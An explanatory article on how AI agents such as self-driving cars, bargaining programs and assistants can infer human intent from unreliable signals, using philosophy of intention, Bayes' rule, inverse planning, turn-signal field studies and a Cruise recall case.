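# How AI agents should interpret unreliable or misleading signals of human intent

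## What are signals of intent, and how do they mislead?

Intent inference means working out what a person is trying to do from what they say and do. An AI agent, a program that takes actions rather than only answering or classifying, faces this task whenever people's plans affect its own. A self-driving car has to judge whether the van ahead will turn. A program that bargains over prices has to judge how much more a buyer will pay, and an assistant has to judge what result its user wants. People announce their plans through turn signals, offers and requests, but they often forget to, make mistakes, change their minds or lie.

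Three invented cases show how signals of intent can mislead. A self-driving car is waiting to pull out of a side road when a car on the main road approaches with its indicator flashing, as if to turn in, but drives straight on. A buyer tells a seller's bargaining program that £9,000 for a used van is "my last offer", then pays £9,400 the next day. A user asks an assistant to delete last year's photographs because she needs room on her full laptop for a software update, but deleting a forgotten folder of old installers would free more space.

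An agent that believed all three people would pull out in front of the car, sell the van for £400 too little and destroy a year of photographs. An agent that ignored such signals would also make mistakes, because most drivers who indicate do turn, some buyers have reached their limit, and most users want roughly what they ask for.

### Intent, signals and cues

Intent is what a person aims to do or bring about, and an observer can only infer it. In their 2020 framework for describing how road users interact, Markkula et al. based their definitions on what an observer could reasonably conclude, because there is no objective way to establish that a road user has a particular intention.

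Philosophers have found intent hard to define even for a single mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates three forms: an intention for the future (to install the update tonight), the further intention with which someone acts (deleting photographs to make room), and the intentional act itself. An agent mostly needs to know the first two, which are what the person plans to do and why. Wanting something most is also not enough to intend it. The van buyer may badly want the van and still have no intention of paying more than £9,000.

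Stated intent is what a person says or signals that they want or will do, and revealed intent is what their behaviour suggests they want or will do. Revealed intent is not always the more reliable of the two, because behaviour can mislead too. One encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone who means to walk home by the shortest route but takes a wrong turn, and so appears to be heading elsewhere. In another of its examples, a man paid to pump water into a house's cistern keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. According to the entry, he poisons the household intentionally but neither intends nor desires the harm, so an observer who inferred his aims from the results would be wrong. Some intentions also leave no trace in behaviour. A reviewer may fully intend to write about a book she has not yet opened, and others could know this only if she told them.

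A signal is something a person does to tell others about their intent, such as indicating, waving or making a claim. A cue is behaviour that gives information about intent without the person meaning it to, such as slowing down before a bend. *The Indexical Voice*, a paper on vocal communication in humans and other primates, describes signals as information "given" and cues as information "given off". The definition is slightly different in biology, where Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, reserves "signal" for behaviour that evolved to affect a receiver whose response evolved along with it. The definition used here for people depends on purpose instead of evolution.

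The literature on machines uses the related terms "explicit" and "implicit" communication in two incompatible ways. For Markkula et al., communication is implicit if the behaviour also changes the road user's own movement or perception. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) adopts an older definition from robotics, under which communication is implicit if nobody meant to communicate. If a driver brakes early so that a pedestrian will notice, the braking is implicit under the first definition and explicit under the second. Whether the communication was deliberate is the more useful test here, because it affects what can go wrong. For example, a driver can forget to indicate before a sharp turn, but the car's path will still show that it is turning.

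The test is awkward to apply because whether early braking is a signal or a cue depends on what the driver meant by it, which is part of what the agent is trying to find out. Cues can also turn into signals. In Smit's example, dogs once bared their teeth only because they were about to bite. Other animals learned to retreat, and the bared teeth evolved into a threat display. Similarly, a buyer who knows that sellers watch for people drifting towards the door can head that way on purpose.

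Once receivers respond to a signal, senders have a reason to fake it. An animal that always threatens, whatever it plans to do, wins every contest against rivals that always back down. Smit concludes that signalling is stable only where it benefits both sides, because otherwise the losing side will eventually change how it responds. How much an agent can rely on a signal therefore depends heavily on whether the sender benefits from being understood.

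### Four ways for a signal to fail

An unreliable signal is often absent or wrong, whether or not anyone means to deceive. A misleading signal points to the wrong intent, by accident or by design. Unreliability is a pattern over many occasions, but even a generally reliable signal can mislead on one of them.

The simplest way a signal can fail is by being absent, as when a driver turns without indicating or a user leaves out the one fact that matters. An agent may then mistake the silence for a signal and conclude, for example, that a driver who isn't indicating will go straight on. That conclusion is justified only to the extent that drivers who plan to turn reliably indicate. Where they often don't, the agent has to rely on cues and on the base rate, which is how common the intent is in such situations before any signal appears. In negotiation, silence is normal and legitimate. Under the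 Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct's *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of fact but generally has no duty to volunteer relevant facts to the other side, so a bargaining program cannot treat what its opponent leaves out as a denial.

A signal can also be mistaken, even when the sender wants to be understood. *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, a section of Britain's Highway Code, warns that another driver may not have cancelled an indicator. It also covers drivers who want to stop just past a side road. If they indicate before reaching the side road, they appear to be turning into it. They do plan to pull in, but the timing of the signal misleads. The user with the full laptop makes a different kind of mistake. She accurately reports what she wants done, but she is wrong about what would best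 serve her purpose.

Repeating a signal doesn't show whether it was a mistake. An indicator that a driver forgot to cancel will flash forty times, but the later flashes add no information to the first few. Information from an independent source, such as whether the car is slowing, is more useful. Asking is better still when the person is cooperative; the user, for example, would be glad to hear about the installers.

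Other signals were accurate when the person sent them but are now out of date. People change their minds, and many intentions depend on unstated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "I intend to read a book tonight," which may hold only if there is nothing on the radio. Even an honest answer to a direct question can go out of date, so an agent has to consider how old a statement is and check again before doing anything hard to undo. It should also avoid averaging old and new preferences. If a traveller asked for an aisle seat last month and a window seat today, a middle seat would satisfy neither request.

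Deception is the hardest case, because the sender is working against the agent. Asking the sender to clarify is unlikely to help, since the reply will probably match the false signal. The agent needs evidence that it can verify or that the sender could not easily fake. It also has to expect senders to adapt. A buyer who learns that the program gives way after the words "last offer" will use them early. Deception can also occur in traffic. Markkula et al. describe a driver who has seen a pedestrian and then deliberately does not look again, to make it clear that the car will not yield. The driver is bluffing if they would in fact brake for a pedestrian who stepped out.

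These failures can look identical from outside. The £9,400 payment does not show whether the buyer lied on the first day or reconsidered overnight, and the right lesson for the next sale depends on which happened. *OntoPret* (Ellis, Severyn and colleagues, 2025), a formal vocabulary that lets machines classify human behaviour, illustrates the same problem with a factory robot. When a worker assembling a kit of parts skips a bin, the worker may have forgotten the part, mistakenly believed that this kit does not need it, or deliberately taken a shortcut under time pressure. The robot can fetch the part, remind the worker or escalate the matter as a safety risk, depending on which explanation it judges likely.

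Their scheme is a classification, and it leaves other software to tell a lapse from a shortcut. It also treats task-oriented behaviour and deception as mutually exclusive, which is doubtful because bluffing is part of the task in its own second example, a poker game. The same applies to the van buyer, since a seller should more or less expect any buyer to make a "last offer" that is not the last.

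Sometimes an agent does not need to work out why a signal was given. The Highway Code advises drivers to watch for other people's signals and proceed only when satisfied that it is safe, which they can do without knowing why an approaching car is indicating.

### Evidence, instruction or promise

An agent can read a signal's content correctly and still mistake its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. First-person statements can be ambiguous in the same way. "I am going to fail this exam", an example in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, is usually a prediction, but a student who planned to fail could say it to express that intention.

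*Intention* (Thompson, 1998) summarises how the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe separated these uses. A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows, writing down whatever goes in. The two lists may end up identical. But if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

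The same test works for an agent. If a signal is evidence of what someone will do and events turn out otherwise, the agent should revise its beliefs. If the signal is an instruction, the agent should change what it does until the world matches the instruction. A promise obliges the speaker to do what they said, even if they never meant to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, an insincere promise is defective but still a promise. A promise therefore entitles the other party to complain if it is broken, but it doesn't by itself show that the speaker will keep it.

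The same signal can mean different things depending on the sender's authority, as British traffic rules show. An ordinary driver's left indicator is evidence that the driver plans to move left, but under the Highway Code it gives them no priority. When a police car comes up behind with blue lights flashing, its left indicator can be an order to pull over, which the driver ahead must obey.

Officially, flashed headlights mean only "I am here", and drivers should never take them as an invitation to proceed. But in the behaviour that Markkula et al. collected from earlier research, drivers flash them to give way, to claim the right to go first, and to make a slower car move over. The first two meanings are opposites. A single gesture can also carry more than one message. A driver who waves a pedestrian across asks the pedestrian to move and also conveys "I will go after you", which the pedestrian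 may reasonably treat as a commitment.

"That is my last offer" sounds like a buyer's promise not to go higher, but by convention it binds almost nobody. An official comment on the Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct lists a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement among the statements that negotiators ordinarily do not take as statements of material fact. The American Bar Association's ethics committee takes the same view of claims about negotiating goals and willingness to compromise, according to The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024). These standards govern lawyers, but they describe a habit that extends beyond the profession. The seller can accept the offer itself, but the word "last" is, at most, weak evidence about the buyer's limit. Economists would call it cheap talk, meaning a message that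 someone can send without giving anything up or being bound by it.

A request to an assistant is usually both an instruction and evidence of a purpose that the user has not mentioned. If a user says "Delete last year's photographs", an assistant that considers only the instruction will delete them, while one that focuses only on the purpose might infer that she wants more space and delete installers without being asked, which she may not want either. Some inference is unavoidable because people often make requests indirectly, as when they ask "Can you pass the salt?" to get the salt. But an assistant can infer a request where there is none. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who asks a smoker "Do you intend to quit?" may hope that the smoker will quit, but has not suggested it.

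### Driving, negotiation and assistance compared

A signal of intent comes from either a principal or a counterpart. A principal is the person the agent acts for, such as an assistant's user. A counterpart is the person or agent on the other side of an interaction, such as another driver or a buyer.

| | Driving | Negotiation | Assistant dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do interests align? | Largely. Nobody wants a crash, but each may want to go first | Partly. Both may want a deal, but a better price for one is a worse price for the other | Mostly. The agent works for the user, though some users hide a purpose |
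| What are the signals? | Indicators, headlights, horn, gestures; speed and position serve as cues | Offers, claims about limits and alternatives; the pace of concessions serves as a cue | Requests, corrections, stated preferences; past choices serve as cues |
| How fast must the agent act? | Within seconds, often less | Minutes to weeks | Usually seconds to minutes, longer for delegated work |
| Can it ask? | Hardly. It can slow down or edge forward and watch the response | Yes, but the answer may be strategic | Yes, at some cost in the user's time and patience |
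| What does a mistake cost? | Injury or death; needless delay if the agent is too cautious | Money, a lost deal, a damaged relationship | Often just wasted work; far more if the action is irreversible |

A driving program on a high-speed road may have only seconds to interpret a signal, since the Highway Code's minimum gap behind the vehicle in front is two seconds. A bargaining program can take a day to check a claim, but the person best placed to answer has a reason not to.

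Over-trust means giving a signal more weight than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so the same signal can deserve trust in one setting and not in another. A signal that is right nineteen times in twenty is reliable enough for choosing a font, but far too unreliable for deciding whether to pull out in front of a moving car.

Real systems often fit two columns at once. The program selling the van receives instructions from the seller, its principal, and claims from the buyer, its counterpart, possibly in the same message thread. It should obey the seller's "Don't go below £9,200" but doubt the buyer's "I won't go above £9,000", even though both state a price limit.

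## How does an agent turn an unreliable signal into a prediction?

The self-driving car waiting at the side road sees an indicator flashing and has to judge how likely the approaching car is to turn. That depends on how common turning is at that junction and how much more often drivers indicate when they are about to turn than when they are not. Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these two quantities into the probability that the car will turn.

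### From base rate to prediction

Suppose 20% of the cars nearing the junction turn into the side road. Of the cars that turn, 75% indicate. Of those that go straight on, 2% have the same indicator flashing, perhaps because the driver forgot to cancel it.

Out of 1,000 cars, 200 turn, and 150 of those indicate. The other 800 go straight on, and 16 of those indicate. Of the 166 cars that indicate, 150 turn, so a car that is indicating has a 90% chance of turning. Of the 834 that don't indicate, 50 turn, or 6%. An agent that assumed every car not indicating would go straight on would be wrong about one in seventeen of those cars.

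The calculation also works without counting cars. By Bayes' rule,

P(turn given signal) = P(signal given turn) × P(turn) ÷ P(signal)

and the formula for going straight on is the same with "straight" in place of "turn". Dividing the first formula by the second cancels P(signal) and leaves

odds of turning after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance of turning divided by the chance of going straight on. The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the signal is from a driver who will turn as from one who won't. The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio of an indicator is 75 ÷ 2 = 37.5, so the odds rise to 0.25 × 37.5, or about 9.4, which is a 90% chance of turning again. The likelihood ratio of an absent indicator is 25 ÷ 98, or roughly 0.26, which lowers the odds to 0.064, a 6% chance.

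An agent should keep the two quantities separate because either can change without the other. At a farm track where only 2% of passing cars turn in, a flashing indicator would mean only a 43% chance of turning, even if drivers indicated as reliably as before.

The base rate can also depend on the driver's surroundings at that moment. *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring* (Pynadath and Wellman, 2013), which dates from 1995, describes a traffic model that works this way. In its example, an observer driving in the middle lane of an American highway sees the car behind move into the right-hand lane. The model gives a 64% chance that the driver is just moving over and a 35% chance that they are overtaking on the right, which it treats as unusual. The chance of overtaking rises to 53% if another car blocks the lane to the observer's left, and to 61%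 if the rest of the road is also clear. The driver behind does the same thing in all three cases, but overtaking on the right makes more sense when the left is blocked.

### Adding a second cue

The car with the flashing indicator is not slowing down. Suppose that at this distance from the junction, 10% of turning cars are holding their speed, compared with 95% of cars going straight on. The likelihood ratio of unchanged speed is 10 ÷ 95, or about 0.105. Multiplying the 9.4 odds of turning by 0.105 gives about 1, so the chance of turning falls from 90% to about 50%. In the count of 1,000 cars, 150 indicate and turn, while 16 indicate and go straight on, and about 15 cars in each group are holding their speed.

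If the car were slowing instead, the ratio would be 90 ÷ 5 = 18 and the chance of turning would be 99.4%. A car that slows without indicating has a 53% chance of turning, so a strong cue can outweigh a missing signal.

Multiplying the ratios like this is only valid if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the driver's intention. Among drivers who will turn, those who indicate must be no more likely to slow than those who don't, and the same must hold among drivers going straight on. Otherwise, the agent counts some of its evidence twice. In the most extreme case, an agent with two cameras treats the same flashing indicator as two signals. It multiplies by 37.5 twice, so for the car that isn't slowing, its estimated probability of a turn rises from 50% to 97%.

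Real correlations are harder to spot. The Highway Code's driver who wants to stop just past the side road indicates and slows down for the same reason. Suppose that 8 of the 16 indicating cars that go straight on are doing this. Then a car that indicates and slows down has a 94% chance of turning, not 99.4%. The agent can fix the error by adding "stopping just beyond the junction" to its list of possible intentions, separate from going straight on.

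Habits also make a person's signals correlated. In Pynadath and Wellman's model, overtaking on the left takes two lane changes, one out and one back, and a separate variable records the turn signal at each stage. The model links the two variables because someone who doesn't signal the first move is unlikely to signal the second. Suppose drivers leave out the signal on 30% of such moves. Then 9% of overtaking drivers would leave out both signals if the omissions were independent, but 30% would if each driver either always signalled or never did. A model without the link would treat two missing signals as much stronger evidence against overtaking than they are.

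The same link lets an agent learn about a particular driver. In the extreme case, a quarter of drivers never indicate and the rest always do when they turn. If the agent has seen this car turn without indicating, it knows the driver is one who never indicates. The absence of an indicator is then no evidence against a turn, and the chance of turning is the base rate of 20% instead of 6%.

Real drivers differ this much, or nearly so. In *Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes*, Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,791 lane changes by 103 drivers on highways around Gothenburg, Sweden. They estimate that a driver whose tendency not to signal is one standard deviation above average has about 15 times the average odds of not signalling at all rather than signalling before the move. The estimate is rough, because only 7% of the lane changes had no signal and eleven professional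 test drivers made nearly 40% of all the lane changes. Still, it supports treating one driver's signals as a habit rather than as separate events.

### Which numbers are measured?

Of the five percentages in the junction example, only the 75% comes from observation. The 20% base rate, the 2% of misleading indicators and both speed figures are assumptions.

The 75% matches *Turn Signal Usage Rate Results* (Ponziani, 2012), a field study of 12,000 vehicles. According to the news report *2012 Field Study Measures Turn Signal Use*, two observers drove around Dayton, Ohio, one counting the vehicles that signalled and the other counting those that did not. Drivers did not signal on 25% of turns and about 48% of lane changes.

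What counted as neglect is less clear. In Ponziani's abstract, an observer sees a vehicle turning where the situation calls for a signal and notes whether the signal is on or off. By that description, an indicator left flashing afterwards would not count as neglect. But Fox Business' *Half of drivers don't use turn signals* and a notice from Buncombe County both include drivers who signalled a lane change and then failed to turn the indicator off. Safety+Health's *Study links failure to use turn signals to distracted driving* and Roos, in *7 (Bad) Reasons Why People Don't Use Their Turn Signals*, describe the lane-change figure as lane changes without a signal. Jokhio and colleagues' summary could fit either version, because it says the observer recorded "unlawful or neglected" use on one counter. The disagreement concerns only the roughly 2,000 lane changes, not the 25% for turns.

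Ponziani also sells an automatic signalling system, Intelliturn, and the paper recommends his patented technology, so he had a commercial reason to find a high rate of neglect. But independent evidence supports his figure for turns. *Characteristics of turn signal use at intersections in baseline naturalistic driving* (2015) found that 108 drivers recorded in instrumented cars did not signal 25% of left turns and 29% of right turns.

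That average combines roads with very different signalling rates. In the 2015 study, the odds of signalling were about five times higher on major and minor surface roads than on local ones. If drivers signal 75% of their turns on the larger roads, fivefold lower odds mean they signal 38% of their turns on local roads. A car on a local road with no indicator on would then have a 14% chance of turning, more than twice the 6% in the example. According to the study, a turn signal alone may be too unreliable to forecast a car's path.

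Drivers also often signal late. In *The Effect of Turn Signal Onset on Lateral Performance Measures*, Lin and Bao examined 31,211 overtaking lane changes on American freeways. Drivers signalled about 70% of them, but in half of those the signal came on only after the car had begun to move across. In Jokhio and colleagues' Swedish data, drivers signalled before the move in 60% of lane changes and after starting it in 33%. An agent predicting a lane change should therefore use the probability that the driver would have signalled by now, which can be half the probability that they will signal at all.

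A more basic limitation is that these field studies only cover vehicles that turned or changed lanes, so they show how often turning drivers indicate but not how often an indicator flashes on a car that goes straight on. The likelihood ratio depends on both rates. If the misleading share were 5% instead of 2%, an indicator would mean a 79% chance of turning, and at 10% it would mean 65%. Sheppard, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-cultural effects on drivers' use of explicit and implicit communicative cues*, suggest that false indicators are probably rarer than missing ones, which fits the 2% assumption but does not supply a number.

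Their experiment also suggests that people learn from local driving how much to trust a vehicle's indicator. In it, 83 British and 100 Malaysian students watched two-second clips of approaching vehicles, each ending just before the vehicle turned or went straight on, and predicted which it would do. The indicator was wrong in half the clips. On a scale where 0 is guessing, the British students' accuracy fell from 2.71 with correct indicators to 0.62 with wrong ones. The Malaysian students' accuracy fell only from 2.46 to 1.79, and drivers in Malaysia reportedly indicate less consistently. Most of the students were inexperienced drivers, and watching clips is easier than driving, but a self-driving car that moves between countries would also need to adjust how much it trusts indicators.

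### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

Counting works at junctions because thousands of drivers pass through them. It is less use when a person is doing something that nobody has recorded before. In that case the agent can calculate the likelihoods by working out what someone with each possible goal would probably do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, developed this approach as a model of how people understand each other. Planning starts with a goal and produces actions, and inverse planning starts with the actions and infers the goal:

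P(goal given actions) is proportional to P(actions given goal) × P(goal)

Each term also depends on the surroundings, such as where the walls and doors are.

The agent needs a rule for how people with a given goal behave. If it assumed that they always take the best route, one wrong turn would rule out the true goal for good. The noisy-rational model assumes instead that people choose better options more often, but not always:

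P(action given goal) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the agent divides by the total over all available actions so that the probabilities add up to 1. β (beta) sets how consistently people pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option.

In the junction example, suppose that for a driver who will turn, slowing now has a value of 0, and holding speed and braking hard later has a value of −2.2. For a driver going straight on, holding speed has a value of 0, and slowing for no reason has a value of −3. At β = 1, exp(−2.2) is 0.11 and exp(0) is 1, so the turning driver holds speed with probability 0.11 ÷ 1.11, or 10%. The other driver holds speed with probability 1 ÷ 1.05, or 95%. These are the percentages we assumed earlier, now derived from the value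 of each action to the driver.

Other values of β lead to very different conclusions about the car that indicates but isn't slowing:

| β | Turning drivers who hold speed | Other drivers who hold speed | Chance that the indicating car turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 82% | 74% |
| 1 | 10% | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | 1% | 99.8% | 10% |

If drivers control their speed at random, unchanged speed is no evidence, and the chance of turning stays at the 90% implied by the indicator. If they control it very consistently, unchanged speed outweighs the indicator, and the chance of turning falls below the 20% base rate. An agent may have to estimate β separately for each person, and if its model of people has the wrong form, no value of β will correct the model.

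Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning by showing 16 people animated dots moving through simple mazes with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the dot went around a wall that stood between it and the goals. If the wall was solid, participants rated two of the goals about equally likely. If the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to one of them, they rated that goal much lower, because a dot heading there would have gone through the gap. The same path led to different predictions depending on which other routes were available. Similarly, unchanged speed is weak evidence that a driver won't turn if the side road has a wide, sweeping entrance that drivers can take without braking.

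The researchers compared several versions of the model with the participants' ratings. The ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with a version in which the dot kept one fixed goal, and 0.97 with a version in which the goal could change. The fixed-goal version could account for a change of direction only as random error, so it fitted best with a low β of 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the changing-goal version. An agent that concludes someone is erratic may therefore have missed that they changed goals.

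A much simpler rule, that the dot is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. It failed mainly when the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path was clear. An agent may need nothing more elaborate for many everyday predictions. The experiment also measured agreement with human judgements, and people could make the same mistakes as the model about what others intend.

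### Combining words with actions

Inverse planning can use speech as well as actions by treating a sentence as something a person with a given plan might say. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces an assistant called CLIPS that does this. The main test of CLIPS was a puzzle in which a person wants one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors, and the assistant can fetch keys or open doors.

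CLIPS assumes that the person works out a plan for themselves and the agent, follows their own part mostly rationally but with some errors, and sometimes mentions part of the plan aloud. For each possible plan, it calculates how probable the person's movements are, and a language model estimates how probable their sentence would be if they wanted to convey some part of that plan. CLIPS multiplies these likelihoods by the starting probability of the plan's goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

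A simplified example with invented numbers shows how combining words and movement improves the prediction. Each of the four gems starts with a 25% chance of being the one the person wants. The person asks for "the red key", which they would do with probability 0.4 if they wanted the yellow or red gem and 0.1 if they wanted the blue or green one. They also walk left, which they would do with probability 0.6 if they wanted the yellow or blue gem and 0.2 otherwise. The yellow gem has a 40% chance based on the words alone, tied with red, and a 38% chance based on the movement alone, tied with blue. Multiplying the two probabilities for each gem and rescaling the results to total 100% gives yellow 60%, red 20%, blue 15% and green 5%.

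In Tan and colleagues' 30 puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both words and actions, 0.55 with only the words, and 0.31 with only the actions, which is barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing at random among four gems. A hundred human participants averaged 0.67. No method could average 1, because in some puzzles the evidence fitted several gems equally well. In a second test, on household tasks such as laying a table, CLIPS averaged 0.63 with both words and actions, 0.37 with only the words, and 0.25 with only the actions.

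Multiplying the probabilities of a person's words and actions risks counting the same evidence twice, as it does with a car's indicator and its change of speed. Tan and colleagues handle this in CLIPS by making both words and actions depend on the person's plan, which accounts for what they share. CLIPS also updates only on what the person says and does, not on the assistant's own behaviour. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still so far might conclude that the person's goal needed no help.

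The method relies on the person wanting to be understood. CLIPS assumes that a request describes part of the speaker's real plan, which is reasonable for a user but unsafe for the van buyer, who might be bluffing. The agent would need to estimate how likely a buyer with more to spend is to say "my last offer." If bluffing buyers say it as often as honest ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent's prediction should stay the same.

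CLIPS is also practical only when there are few possible goals, because it checks every one. NUS Computing's *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* (2025) describes an earlier program of Tan's that keeps a manageable sample of possible goals and updates their probabilities after each new action.

### From belief to decision

An agent needs more than a probability to decide what to do. CLIPS chooses its action in a separate step, by weighting the cost of each outcome by its probability and comparing the expected costs. In one of Tan and colleagues' puzzles, the person asks for a red door to be opened, and there are two. One door leads to both of the gems the person might want, so the assistant opens that one without settling which gem it is.

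At the junction the losses are far less even. Suppose that a crash is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for the other car to pass, and that pulling out always causes a crash if that car goes straight on. If p is the chance that it turns, pulling out has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 1,000, and waiting has a loss of 1. Pulling out is better only if p is above 99.9%. At 99% its expected loss is 10, and at the 90% that an indicator gives, it is about 100.

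Even if the car is both indicating and slowing, which makes a turn 99.4% likely, pulling out is on average about six times as bad as waiting. The agent would need further independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6, such as seeing the car start to steer into the side road. The threshold also depends on what is assumed about crashes. If the other driver would brake in time nine times out of ten, it falls to 99%. If a crash is also 10,000 times as bad as waiting, which is plausible for a serious one, it rises back to 99.9%. The threshold can be much lower when mistakes are less serious. An assistant for which a wrong guess is twice as bad as asking a question should act on any belief above 50%.

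High thresholds make rare errors important. If half of the misleading indicators belong to drivers who are slowing to stop just past the junction, the 99.4% probability falls to 94% and the expected loss from pulling out rises about tenfold, from about 6 to 59. None of the field studies counted these unusual drivers.

An agent should also not let the harm an outcome would cause change its estimate of how likely that outcome is, for example by rounding up the chance of the most dangerous one. The students in Sheppard and colleagues' experiment may have done this. When the indicator was wrong, they tended to answer "turn" too often, and the researchers suggest that this was the safer mistake. The vehicle in the clips was coming towards the viewer and might cut across their path, so wrongly expecting it to turn would only make them slow down needlessly. The tendency could equally reflect a belief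 that false indicators are rare, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. For the car waiting at the side road, wrongly expecting a turn is the more dangerous mistake, because the car may then pull out and be hit.

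## How do self-driving cars read lights, lanes and gestures, and why do they misread them?

The junction example assumed that the waiting car could see the indicator. A real self-driving car first has to find a small flashing light in its camera images, then work out what the light means and where the other vehicle will go. It can make a mistake at any of these steps, and a better camera helps only with the first.

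### From a flashing light to a predicted path

Self-driving software traditionally works in stages, as Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues describe in *When Stopping Fails* (2026). Perception software finds and labels nearby objects using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Prediction software estimates where each object will go, planning software chooses a path that avoids them, and control software steers and brakes. Some newer systems merge several of these stages.

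A flashing indicator is dark about half the time, and in a single image it then looks the same as one that is switched off. DeepSignals (Frossard, Kee and Urtasun, 2019), an early neural network for reading indicators, therefore used video, combining where the lights were on a vehicle with how they changed over time. The paper reports high per-frame accuracy in tests on more than a million frames. Even in video, a left indicator can look the same as hazard lights if a parked van hides the other side of the vehicle. Hazard lights usually mean that the driver has stopped or is about to.

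A self-driving car can correctly detect that an indicator is flashing and still mispredict what the driver will do. The Highway Code warns about uncancelled indicators, which can lead the car to predict a turn that never comes. The car also has to combine the indicator with a map of the lanes, because a driver signalling left may be changing lanes, turning at the next junction or pulling into a driveway.

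Apart from using indicators, road users seldom signal to each other. Lee and colleagues (2021) observed 701 interactions between drivers and pedestrians in three European countries and rarely saw anyone honk, flash their headlights or gesture. Pedestrians communicate explicitly in 2.7% of road crossings, according to a figure cited in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025).

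Because so few pedestrians gesture, false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of real gestures but wrongly reports one for 10% of pedestrians who don't gesture. In 1,000 crossings, 27 pedestrians gesture. The detector catches about 24 of them but also reports gestures from about 97 of the other 973, so about four out of five reported gestures would be false.

Cars therefore have to rely mostly on cues. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, predict lane changes on highways without indicator data. Their program uses a vehicle's speed and acceleration, along and across the road, and the positions and relative speeds of the vehicles around it. It estimates the probability that the driver will stay in lane, move left or move right within a set time of one to six seconds.

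The program is a recursive Bayesian filter, which means that it applies Bayes' rule repeatedly and uses each result as the starting point for the next:

new belief in an intention is proportional to P(observation given intention) × P(intention, allowing for a change of mind since the last update)

In an invented example, a driver has a 10% chance of being about to move left and a 90% chance of staying in lane, and the estimate is updated every second. In that second, 2% of drivers who were staying decide to move, and 10% of those who were about to move change their minds. Before any new observation, the chance of a move is therefore 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 10.8%. The driver's car then drifts towards the left-hand line. This drift is six times as likely if the driver is about to move than if the driver is staying in lane, so the chance of a move rises to 42%.

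A lorry now blocks the view for a second. The filter has no new observation, so it only adjusts for a possible change of mind, and the chance slips to 39%. If the program had instead filled the gap with a typical value, such as no sideways drift, and that value had a likelihood ratio of 0.3, the chance would have dropped to 16%, a much more confident estimate based on no new evidence.

Sometimes only part of an observation is missing. One version of the filter models how all the measurements vary together for each intention, so it can calculate the probability of the available measurements and ignore the rest. A second version, built from decision trees, suits larger sets of measurements but needs the missing values filled in. Kılınç and colleagues also calibrate the probabilities, so that lane changes follow about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence. A planner needs accurate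 probabilities to compare expected losses.

Their data come from highways in sunny daytime weather, and they deleted observations at random to imitate sensor failures. Real gaps are less random, since the lorry that hides a car may also be the reason its driver wants to change lanes. They also define intention by what the driver does next, so a driver who plans to change lanes and then changes their mind counts as staying in lane. This definition is sensible for avoiding collisions, but it means they are predicting behaviour rather than intent.

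The filter also makes predictions flip back and forth less often, but it can slow the response when a driver suddenly does something else.

### A speeding car in the right-turn lane

On 3 June 2022 a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, began an unprotected left turn, one where no signal holds back oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for right turns and buses. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), its car predicted that the oncoming car would turn right into its path, and braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The oncoming car then left the turning lane, went straight through the junction and hit the Cruise car's rear right side.

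The other car's lane suggested a right turn, but its speed suggested that it was going straight on. Suppose that 95% of cars in such a lane turn right, or odds of 19 to 1, and the rest go straight on to get past the queue. Suppose also that 1% of the drivers who turn are still doing 40 mph this close to the junction, compared with 30% of those who go straight on. Seeing the car at 40 mph then divides the odds of a turn by 30, to about 0.63, a 39% chance. With these invented figures, the Cruise car should have been close to undecided.

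A car's speed becomes stronger evidence of whether it will turn as it gets closer to the corner. Taking a corner with a radius of 10 metres at 40 mph would require a sideways force of more than three times the car's weight, and ordinary tyres on a dry road can provide a little less than the car's weight. The driver would have to slow to about 20 mph first, which takes roughly 17 metres of hard braking. A car that is closer than that and still doing 40 mph cannot make the turn, whatever its driver intends. The recall report doesn't give the distance at which the Cruise car made its prediction, so this test might not have ruled out a turn in time.

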